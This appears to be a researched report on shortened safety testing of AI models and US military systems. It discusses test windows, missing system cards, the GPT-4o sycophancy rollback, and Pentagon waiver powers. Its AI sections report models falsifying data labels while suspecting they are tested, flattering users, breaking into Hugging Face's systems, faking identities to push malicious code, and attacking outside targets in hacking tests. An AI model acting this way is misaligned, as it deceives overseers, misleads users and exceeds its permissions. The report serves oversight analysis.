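A few days of testing with a generous quota of runs can produce more data than several weeks with a small one. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and on two of them it had permission to run tests in large numbers. It ran the model 30,000 times in one simulated research task. At a cap of 1,000 runs a day, that task alone would have taken a month.

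But Apollo's main problem was that Astra often suspected it was being tested. Its written reasoning showed this suspicion in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. In 10,000 ordinary runs of that task, Astra falsified data labels 17 times, or 0.17%, compared with 36 times in 100 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Given this awareness and the limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Another 30,000 runs of the same task would not solve this problem. Apollo would have to build tests that the model doesn't recognize, which is slow work for people.

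Testers also need time to check the fix after they find a fault. When a problem came up with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that in its own campaigns with outside attackers the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the UK institute couldn't properly test that final version, and argues that the public has only OpenAI's word for its safety. Using outside attackers makes the results somewhat more credible, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the results. Similarly, the Army said it had dealt with vulnerabilities in its intelligence system but had not verified the fixes.

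### What testers complained about in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, including o3, which it was about to release. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. They described less thorough tests and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

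The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. None of these accounts mentions a program falling behind its own schedule.

The report contrasted the days some testers had with o3 with six months for GPT-4. This makes the decline look steeper than it was, because it compares the whole testing period for GPT-4 with the shortest windows for o3. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but its system card doesn't state how long each of them had access. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini. The report is still fair evidence that some testers had far less time than before, because eight people who knew the process said so.

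OpenAI had committed to giving a model extra training on dangerous material to see how much help it could provide, at worst, with biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that nobody has set a standard procedure for such tests, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

By July 2026, testers were making similar complaints about several companies. Some told Axios that they now had days for testing instead of weeks. Tests had also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a harder version of a hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against governments.

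Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that one reason testers don't insist on more time is that companies let outsiders see unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited, and proposals for mandatory waiting periods and audits are partly an attempt to change this arrangement.

When access is voluntary, a developer can withhold it. Anthropic had let the UK institute test earlier models, including Mythos 5, but declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. Ticong could find no explanation for the change. Security rules are one possible reason, since only selected US organizations could use the model at the time. The underlying model did get some outside testing from METR, whose findings were consistent with Anthropic's own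 low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. Nothing suggests that a rushed schedule kept the UK institute from testing Mythos 5.1.

### Late and missing system cards

Even when testers have enough time, the public can't judge their work until the developer publishes it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On April 2 a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

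Google had promised more than that at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish safety reports for all major new models more powerful than the existing ones. It made similar promises to the G7 countries later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google also didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

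Google may have finished every planned test and fallen behind only on writing the model card. Without the card, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were finished, and most people start using a model in its first weeks. A hospital choosing a model in early April 2025 would have had to take Google's statement on trust.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026, but published a system card that covered only Thinking. Critics argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky tasks, including some biological research, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety evaluations of it.

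The critics later softened part of this. Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. OpenAI had treated such versions this way since o3-pro in 2025, arguing that they use a model it has already tested. That argument is reasonable for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but weaker for tests of what a model can do, because the extra attempts are meant to make it do more. OpenAI accepted this point for GPT-5, when it relied mostly on the ordinary version's results but also ran biological tests on the Pro version because the ordinary one was already close to a danger threshold. Whether OpenAI did the same privately for GPT-5.4 Pro is unknown.

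### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A developer can also run every check it had planned and still release a faulty model. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts.

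By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released despite its problems.

The automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while sycophancy affects people who mean no harm.

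OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model before launch, and several said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's managers chose the favorable numbers over these impressions, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

A test for sycophancy would have settled the matter, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. Yet its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

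The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make it more agreeable. The trial then used the same kind of ratings as one measure of success, so a model that had learned to please users would score well on that measure.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a late program, a rival launch or a shortage of time. A company explaining its own mistake may prefer to blame its tests rather than haste. OpenAI's tests did have a gap, though, and another week of the same tests would probably have given the same good results. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out why the experts were uneasy. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

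### How developers defend short windows

OpenAI's first defense is automation. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, responded to the Financial Times report by saying that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly because software now does much of the testing. Apollo's 30,000 runs within three days support his claim, but the GPT-4o update is evidence against it, since automated tests measure only what someone has thought to look for.

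Developers also start outside tests before the model is finished. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has given testers early versions since GPT-4. This can add weeks to the testing window, but the testers report on a version that the developer later changes. A former OpenAI employee called the practice bad in the Financial Times report, and OpenAI replied that the early versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests, while Meta said it had released exactly the version it tested.

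Most late changes are probably harmless, but OpenAI believes the GPT-4o update went wrong because several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had a bad effect together. A developer can check for such effects with fairly little extra work by repeating a sample of the outside tests on the final version.

Testers can learn more in a short window if they have better access. OpenAI gives some testers a version without the usual safeguards, so they can measure the model's abilities without having to get past its refusals, and lets others read the model's reasoning. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks instead of repeating its costly experiments. It changed some of those experiments as a result.

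These arrangements give OpenAI some influence over what the public learns. It offers to pay testers whatever their results, but they need its approval to publish anything about an unreleased model. METR, which accepts free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment from the company, has said that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions.

Staged release is the last defense. A developer starts with a few customers and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days can be enough to expose an obvious fault, as with the GPT-4o update, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, or a user patiently planning an attack, would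 probably take longer to notice.

Frequent releases make all these defenses harder to maintain. According to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, version 6.1 already existed soon after Astra came out, and OpenAI could largely train such a version within a week. Four weeks of outside testing would then take longer than the training. Testers could reserve the full four weeks for versions that differ greatly from the last one, but they would need quick tests to identify them.

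### Is testing just before release too late?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks outside testers should start while a model is still being trained, because a capable model with bad aims can do harm before its developer finishes training or testing it. He thinks the debate over how many days or weeks testers get before release overlooks this larger problem. Apollo would get more work if developers agreed, but an incident in July 2026 supports his argument. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test.

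Staff at AI companies also use new models long before customers can. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many teams inside the company had access to it. Meta said outside tests of its model Muse Spark finished before many of its teams had access. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may therefore be testing a model that thousands of employees already rely on.

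After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its internal rules. A new model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, its use is restricted at first, and OpenAI monitors everything it does with software tools. If these internal checks work, they address much of Hobbhahn's worry. Astra may be harder to monitor because its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

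Earlier outside testing carries its own risks. Before Mythos 5.1 came out, the UK institute ran 122 hacking tests with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of them, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. One agent invented false identities to persuade the manager of a real software project to accept malicious code. The manager refused, and investigators found no real harm. In response, Anthropic temporarily paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls.

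Hobbhahn's argument also doesn't apply equally to every danger. A sycophantic model does most of its damage once millions of people talk to it, and criminals usually can't misuse a model until they can get it, so the weeks before release remain the right time to look for those problems. For a model that can act on its own, the important date is when it first gets access to real systems. The UK institute tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. An OpenAI engineer would have wanted these results before giving Astra a similar task.

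## Which checks are cut first?

Organizations in a hurry most often cut the tests that most closely resemble real use, particularly security tests and trials run by people outside the project. Outside testers of AI models get only a few days of access, and many weapon testers are similarly limited. Organizations usually keep documents and official approvals, though they sometimes weaken them. Records rarely show the order in which managers made their cuts, so "first" here means most often rather than earliest.

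### Six ways to cut a check

Suppose the headquarters planned a six-week trial in which ordinary analysts would use its report-sorting software. Six things could happen to that trial:

- **Dropped:** nobody runs it, before or after launch.
- **Shortened:** the analysts get two weeks, or they try the software on only one kind of report.
- **Postponed:** the analysts start relying on the software on Monday, and the trial follows in the autumn.
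- **Waived:** an official with the authority to do so decides that the trial isn't necessary.
- **Different version:** the analysts try one version, and the contractor then delivers another.
- **Overruled:** the analysts finish the trial and report serious faults, and the general fields the software anyway.

Someone normally has to sign a waiver, and an overruled test leaves a report that can be read later. Testing a different version is easier to miss, because the result may look clean even though nobody uses the version tested. A postponed test can be dropped without anyone deciding to drop it, for example if the people who were going to run it move to other jobs.

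### The record in nine cases

The table applies these six outcomes to nine cases. "Done" means the check took place, and "absent" means it didn't and there is no sign that anyone had planned it. "Silent" means the public record doesn't show what happened. The Army platform is the successor to DCGS-A. For the two AI models, the whole-system test is the developer's own.

| Check | Army platform | NGC2 | Maven | Phoenix | HealthCare.gov | TSB | VA chat tools | GPT-4o update | GPT-5.5 |
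|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system test | Silent | Silent | Silent | Dropped | Dropped | Shortened | Absent | Done | Done |
| Load test | Silent | Shortened | Silent | Silent | Shortened | Dropped | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Security assessment | Shortened | Postponed | Done | Postponed | Postponed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Independent or expert test | Postponed | Silent | Silent | Overruled | Overruled | Silent | Silent | Overruled | Version |
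| Limited pilot | Silent | Done | Silent | Dropped | Silent | Done | Silent | Done | Silent |
| User training | Silent | Silent | Postponed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Safety or privacy documents | Silent | Silent | Silent | Shortened | Shortened | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Monitoring | Silent | Absent | Silent | Silent | Absent | Silent | Absent | Done | Silent |
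| Fallback | Silent | Done | Silent | Shortened | Silent | Absent | Silent | Done | Silent |

The outcome is unrecorded in 47 of the 81 entries, and 20 of the other 34 show a cut. Independent or expert tests were cut at the highest rate, in all five cases with a recorded outcome. Security assessments came next, with cuts in four of five. Three of the four pilots with a recorded outcome went ahead.

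Managers shortened seven checks, postponed five, and dropped four. None of the entries is a formal waiver, which fits the small number of waivers FedScoop found in federal agencies. Managers may prefer to reschedule a check rather than sign a statement that it is unnecessary.

Some entries could reasonably go in other rows, and moving two or three would change the order of the rows. TSB tested one data center and launched with two, so its load test could count as a test of a different version. Phoenix's executives failed to consider Gartner's advice rather than overruling it, and OpenAI's expert testers had reported an uneasy feeling about GPT-4o rather than a specific fault.

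A bigger problem is how the cases were selected. Thirteen of the 20 cuts come from Phoenix, HealthCare.gov and TSB, which investigators examined closely because they failed. If another bank skipped the same test as TSB and had no trouble, probably nobody wrote a report about it. A fairer test of the ranking would use programs chosen for some reason other than failure.

### Security assessments in weapon programs

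GAO picks weapon programs for its annual assessment by their cost and stage of development, so its sample includes healthy programs as well as troubled ones. For the 2026 edition, GAO asked middle-tier programs whether they had completed, or planned to complete, certain key cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next acquisition route. Only four of 19 (21%) said yes, compared with three of 12 (25%) a year earlier. One more yes would have reversed the fall, so the low share in both years is more informative than the change. The number of major programs that finished these assessments before the relevant event also fell.

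Pentagon guidance recommended this timing but didn't require it. Several programs told GAO that they had done other security tests, or would do them, later than the guidance advised. Most of these assessments therefore count as postponed rather than dropped, although some programs reported only plans, which they may not carry out.

Security plans are cut much less often than security tests. In 2024 GAO found that all 58 programs it reviewed had an approved cybersecurity strategy or intended to get one, and that 48 covered cybersecurity in a key requirements document. Yet the same programs did not consistently complete their cybersecurity assessments on time. Writing a strategy takes some staff hours, whereas an assessment needs a working system and specialists to attack it, and may reveal flaws that are expensive to fix.

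Two programs to modernize the B-52 bomber, one replacing its engines and the other its radar, both plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, when repairs are harder to fit in and pay for. The engine program expected to enter development nearly two years late, and the radar program expects to start production nearly 31 months late.

The programs chose this timing in their plans rather than under last-minute pressure, so delays aren't clearly the reason for it. The radar program also plans to decide on production after very little flight testing. Its officials consider the risk acceptable because fighter aircraft already use a mature version of the radar. That supports relying on the radar itself more than on the software that connects it to a 1950s bomber.

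A sensor upgrade for the F-22 fighter is a much clearer example of a delay shortening a test. A component failed, the hardware arrived late, and the first flight test moved from March to May 2026. The program kept its September finish date and reported that it would spend less time on flight tests. It was also buying 30 sets of hardware in advance, so a fault found in flight could be costly. Officials said they had accepted the risk to meet an urgent need, though they were also considering a later move to regular production.

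### Which tests did not happen in fiscal 2025

DOT&E likewise chooses programs for their size, importance or political interest rather than because they failed. In the year to September 30, 2025, it judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Testing therefore fell short in 38%, roughly the same share as in the previous nine years. The 26 exclude systems that nobody tested, so the share of all systems with gaps in their testing is presumably higher.

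The office gives several reasons for the shortfalls. Some systems had no operational test before early fielding, and for others the tested version did not represent the one in service. Testers also lacked realistic ranges, good simulations or enough data, and cybersecurity testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems. The report doesn't give the number of evaluations each problem affected, so it doesn't show which was most common.

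Its entries on individual programs are more specific about why a test didn't go ahead as planned.

| System | What happened to the test | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint command and control system | Two security tests moved from fiscal 2025 to 2026 | The site was unavailable |
| Detector for biological weapons | Operational test moved from summer to late 2025 | Troops were unavailable |
| Identity and login services | No operational test in fiscal 2025 | The responsible agency did not pay for one |
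| Network shared with allies | All operational testing paused | The program was moving to another agency |
| Collaboration software for the US, UK and Australia | Early assessment postponed | Technical problems |
| Apps for treating patients in the field | Test went ahead, but DOT&E neither approved the final plan nor watched | DOT&E had lost staff in its restructuring |

Only the collaboration software clearly had a problem with the system or its setup. Four of the other entries cite a lack of a site, troops, money or staff, and the network shared with allies was changing hands. No entry gives a late program as the reason, although a brief entry may omit a schedule problem that caused the shortage. The findings are good evidence that realistic tests are easily disrupted, but weaker evidence that schedule delays are the cause.

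When a test is postponed, the system's release is sometimes postponed too. The Pentagon still planned to wait for the test report before deciding on full-scale production of the biological detector. But the program had already given Special Operations Command the component that identifies the biological agent in July 2025.

Test results can also be published too late to affect a system's rollout. The military's new electronic health record was in use at all its major hospitals and clinics by March 2024. Testers had examined its billing component in fiscal 2023, but DOT&E didn't publish its independent evaluation until February 2025, after hospitals had been using the component for months. DOT&E found that the component did not work effectively for the whole billing process and that staff had not received enough training. Program managers probably knew much of this before publication, since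 they had already addressed several of the findings.

The order was different for the tools that US Cyber Command uses to attack and defend computer networks, where security testing was cut less than tests of whether the tools worked. The military services kept fielding parts of this collection after limited operational testing, most of which concerned resistance to cyberattack, and DOT&E still couldn't judge whether the whole collection was effective. This case may be unusual, because cyber specialists had both the skills and the motive to test security, but it counts against any claim that security testing is always cut first.

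A weapon's faults can delay the tests that could reveal more of them, as happened with the Navy's new anti-radar missile. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three tests against simulated air defenses in fiscal 2025 succeeded, and the program postponed other tests while it dealt with the problems. DOT&E expects the main operational test only after the missile reaches initial operational capability, which the Navy plans for early fiscal 2027. The missile's poor results make that test more useful, but they have also helped delay it until after crews can start using the weapon.

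### What gives way in software and AI teams

Research on software teams covers ordinary projects as well as failures, but few studies track every check in the same project. In the studies described earlier, developers under pressure to deliver reviewed each other's code less often or less thoroughly.

Yet the developers surveyed about AI-assisted coding reported no clear rise in code changes that lacked evidence of adequate testing. This suggests that companies cut careful review by colleagues before they cut routine tests, at least where testing is automated. Reading code properly takes a colleague an afternoon, while a computer can rerun tests overnight with little human effort.

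These measures cover reviews of individual code changes, not trials of a whole system before launch. A team could run thousands of automated tests and still drop the one trial that would have shown how customers use the product. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, which passed its automated tests.

Interviews with people who work on responsible AI, such as the product manager who described secret launch dates, help explain how reviewers lose time and influence, but they don't show how often teams drop each review.

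### Why these checks and not others

The simplest explanation is that the last check gets whatever time is left. This explains the F-22's shorter flight tests and TSB's overlapping tests well. It doesn't explain why the B-52 programs planned to run security tests after production started, even though the guidance placed those tests during development. It also doesn't explain why Phoenix's executives canceled their pilot eight months before launch, or why organizations rarely leave out authorization to operate, which also comes late.

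Another possibility is that managers find it easier to cut checks that other people carry out. DOT&E's report gives this considerable support, because the missing tests often needed troops, sites or staff that the program did not control. A joint test command went ahead with the test of the apps for treating patients, while DOT&E, which is further removed from the program, dropped out. OpenAI tested the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards itself, but the UK institute could not test that version properly.

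Outside tests also usually come last, so it is hard to tell whether they are cut because of their timing or because outsiders run them. TSB's missing load test is one of the few cases that separate the two explanations, since it was the bank's own test. Cases like this suggest that outside checks are more likely to be cut, but that internal checks are also at risk.

Managers may cut checks because a check that finds no problems seems to have achieved nothing. If a security team finds no way into the software, the software is unchanged and the team's fee looks wasted. Less testing can also make a system look safer, because a manager who sees few reported weaknesses might wrongly conclude that there are few to find. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) quotes GAO's view that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its weapons' vulnerabilities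 because its testing was limited.

But managers in the best-documented cases had already seen many problems. Phoenix's executives canceled the pilot because the software was unstable, and TSB lowered its load target after the system missed the original one. They were avoiding bad news or a delay, not saving money on a test they expected to pass. DOT&E's results also give managers little reason to expect a pass. Of the systems it could assess in fiscal 2025, it found only four of 11 fully effective and six of 12 fully survivable. Weakness against cyberattack caused most of the survivability problems. The invisible value of testing may influence some decisions but has the weakest support of the four explanations.

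The remaining explanation is that managers cut the checks they are free to cut. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the VA. Its chat tools could draft many of the same notes as its AI scribe, but they went without the testing and monitoring that the rules required for the scribe.

Military oversight shows a similar pattern. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier acquisition programs were on the oversight list of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its work on such programs. In its June 2026 review, GAO asked whether Congress needs to require that oversight explicitly.

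In May 2025, the Defense Secretary ordered DOT&E to eliminate any functions the law did not require. According to GAO, the oversight list fell 35%, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Not all of that drop reflects lost oversight, because the office also merged some entries and removed programs that no longer met its criteria. Some removals made sense, such as dropping a chemical weapons detector whose development had stabilized.

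Legal requirements seem to best explain which checks survive, while position in the schedule best explains which ones lose time. The case record and the F-22 support the schedule explanation, and DOT&E's list of missing resources supports the explanation about outsiders. GAO's cybersecurity counts fit the legal explanation fairly well, because the guidance only recommended when to do the assessments. But the counts can't show that a binding rule would have worked better, because GAO had no similar programs under such a rule for comparison.

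### How firm is the order?

The nine cases and two kinds of evidence that don't depend on failure, from GAO and DOT&E, indicate that realistic tests are more likely to be cut than paperwork. That part of the ranking is fairly firm for large government programs. However, most of the evidence comes from the US military, and the software studies measure different things, so it is less certain that a hospital or an AI company would cut its checks in the same order.

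The evidence for the order among the realistic tests is much weaker. Independent tests rank ahead of security assessments in the table by only one case, and the order is reversed for Cyber Command's tools. Training, monitoring and fallback plans may also disappear more often than the table suggests, because investigators write less about them. Eight of the nine entries for training contain no information. A sound ranking would need the original test plans of many programs, including successful ones, and a record of what testers finally did.

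### Which checks survive?

A check is least likely to be cut if the system can't go live without it. Software on a government network needs an authorization to operate. HealthCare.gov launched with tests missing, but the requirement forced a senior official to accept the risk and set a deadline for completing them.

Test plans are also rarely cut, perhaps because approving a plan doesn't require anyone to find a ship or a squadron for the test. DOT&E approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025 and refused only one. But it often attached conditions, citing problems such as too few resources or too few planned test events. A manager can therefore have an approved plan but lack what testers need to carry it out.

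A technical problem can prevent early fielding more effectively than a required sign-off. The F-35 fighter program struggled to produce stable software for its operational testers during fiscal 2025. Testing of one version intended for existing aircraft began only in September, and the program fielded no new combat capability that year. Pilots had to wait for new capability, but the delay kept unstable software out of regular service.

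US law gives some operational tests similar protection. A major weapon program must complete initial operational testing, though it doesn't have to pass, before it moves beyond low-rate production. The law doesn't stop a service from using early copies before then, so the Navy's anti-radar missile could enter service before its main operational test.

The F-35 shows the limit of that protection. The Pentagon announced in March 2024 that it had approved full-rate production, nine years after the aircraft entered service. A month earlier, according to Defense Daily, DOT&E had reported serious shortcomings. Officials may have had good reasons to proceed, such as the cost of interrupting production or improvements already on the way. But with the aircraft in service for so long, refusing approval would have been very hard whatever the testers found.

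## Who can waive the checks in the US military, and what has changed since 2025?

Pentagon officials can waive checks that only the department's own rules require, but they can waive checks required by Congress only if the law allows exceptions. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its independent test office by about half and created a board that can waive the department's own requirements when they slow AI down.

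### Who decides what

Each program has a decision authority, who decides whether it may move from development to production and into service. An authorizing official separately decides whether the system may run on a network. In *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University study, Carroll (2026) traces the authorizing official's power to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting its systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates the work to the services and combatant commands, which appoint authorizing officials. Only a government official can accept the risk, although contractors can assess it.

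The Pentagon keeps authorization separate from acquisition so that cost and schedule don't override security. As a result, a program manager gets credit for delivering on time, while an authorizing official is held responsible for data breaches but faces no consequences for delay.

The third party is DOT&E, the test office Congress created in 1983. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, it advises the defense secretary on operational testing and on live-fire testing, in which testers fire real weapons to see what damage they do. The president nominates its director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. DOT&E approves test plans and reports test results, but it doesn't decide whether to field a system.

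The trial version at the headquarters isn't a formal program, so it may have no decision authority and may not be on DOT&E's oversight list. The authorizing official may be the only one of the three who has to approve it.

### Which checks the law protects

The table sorts checks described earlier by whether law or policy requires them. Its last column is an interpretation of the board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements", because no official list of them exists.

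| Check | Source of the requirement | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major weapon program before full production | Law | No |
| A government official's responsibility for a system's security | Law | No |
| The particular forms and security measures an authorizing official requests | Mostly policy | Probably, for many of them |
| Independent test data that developers have not seen | Pentagon manual | Probably |
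| Key cybersecurity assessments before a program's next stage | Guidance that only recommends the timing | No waiver needed |
| DOT&E oversight of a middle-tier program | No explicit requirement | No waiver needed |

Authorization to operate is only partly required by law. FISMA requires a security program based on standards from NIST, whose catalog lists more than 1,000 security measures, but NIST expects organizations to choose the ones that suit their mission. The board therefore probably can't let software run without someone accountable for the risk, but it could remove much of the paperwork.

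The law covers fewer AI systems than the first row might suggest. The headquarters' report-sorting software, like many other AI tools, would probably be too small to count as a major weapon program. Whether these systems get an independent test of how well they do their job depends mostly on policy rather than law.

A service can also choose a route with fewer requirements. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done this.

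### The cut to the test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025, to eliminate DOT&E's non-statutory functions also cut its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, a 52% cut from the 94 staff reported by Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Officials had seven days to notify the civilians who would lose their positions and to end the office's contractor support.

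Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Cutting 49 jobs would save far less than that, so most of the expected savings presumably came from ending contractors' work.

The Pentagon later restored some of the civilian positions, but unevenly. GAO counted 89 authorized positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The team that assesses cybersecurity fell from ten positions to five and then rose to nine, while the group covering land warfare fell from 19 to four and had only five in January.

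DOT&E's oversight list had also shrunk, from 265 programs to 173, but its staff shrank faster. Before the staff cut, DOT&E had about three programs for each civilian position. It had almost six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026, assuming the list stayed at 173.

The officers who follow individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A stopped support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. However, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

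The staff cut could weaken a legally required test without anyone waiving it. An overloaded officer can still approve a test plan and write a report, but has less time to notice anything the plan leaves out. The law protects the office's core duties, but it didn't prevent Hegseth from reducing the staff who carry them out. GAO has asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight Congress expects.

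### The January 2026 AI strategy and its board

In November 2025 the Pentagon adopted an acquisition strategy that puts speed first. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, addressed testing more directly in its AI strategy, a memo that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026.

Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to activities that affect how fast it can field AI, including authorizations to operate, testing and certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board can pass other obstacles up to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). Feinberg can't set aside a law either, but he can settle disputes between offices.

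In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that the department must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was telling officials to worry more about delay than about AI that sometimes does the wrong thing. But the sentence appears in a paragraph about speed, so he may have meant imperfect agreement among the Pentagon's offices. He gave no estimate of the risks in either case, and how they compare with the danger of delay must differ between a tool that drafts memos and one that recommends targets.

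The strategy also measures success mostly by speed and use. The Pentagon's AI office must report how quickly projects deploy AI, and later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, which might catch some factual errors. But he did not ask for a count of completed tests, so a manager who finishes every test gets no credit in these figures.

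He also wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, or about 21 working days. If an outside evaluation started at release and lasted the 20 business days in the European code, it would leave almost no time to correct faults or train users.

The research and engineering directorate now has both schedule and oversight duties. Its head, Emil Michael, oversees the AI office, which has to deliver quickly, but also the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center and the board that can waive checks. Combining these duties, as Feinberg later did with Maven's authorization, may settle disputes faster, but it weakens the separation between security and schedule that Carroll describes.

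Suppose the manager of the headquarters' late program faces a three-month wait for an independent test that only a Pentagon manual requires. She has always been able to ask for an exception or move the delivery date, and now she can also go to a board whose purpose is to remove delays. The board might refuse, or approve a shorter test. Hegseth cited military rivalry and slow approvals to justify the strategy, not any particular late program, but late programs have the most reason to use it.

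No waiver granted by the board appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has dropped important tests, removed duplicate forms or waived very little. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its decisions, but civilian agencies must publish a summary when they waive a safeguard for high-impact AI.

The Pentagon still checks AI products. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing. That was only one product, but the department is also still writing procedures. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on September 8.

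### What the president and Congress added

President Trump issued broader instructions on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and requires "rigorous" testing of security and function. The memorandum isn't a law, but a Pentagon board presumably can't waive a presidential order.

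Several of its provisions could strengthen testing:

- Within 90 days, the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which it must now review every year.
- In the same period, White House officials had to plan for more computing power and an AI test range, if money is available.
- Within 120 days, by early October, defense and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks.

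Standard methods would help testers who now have to design each evaluation from scratch. But the memorandum doesn't assign a particular office to run the tests.

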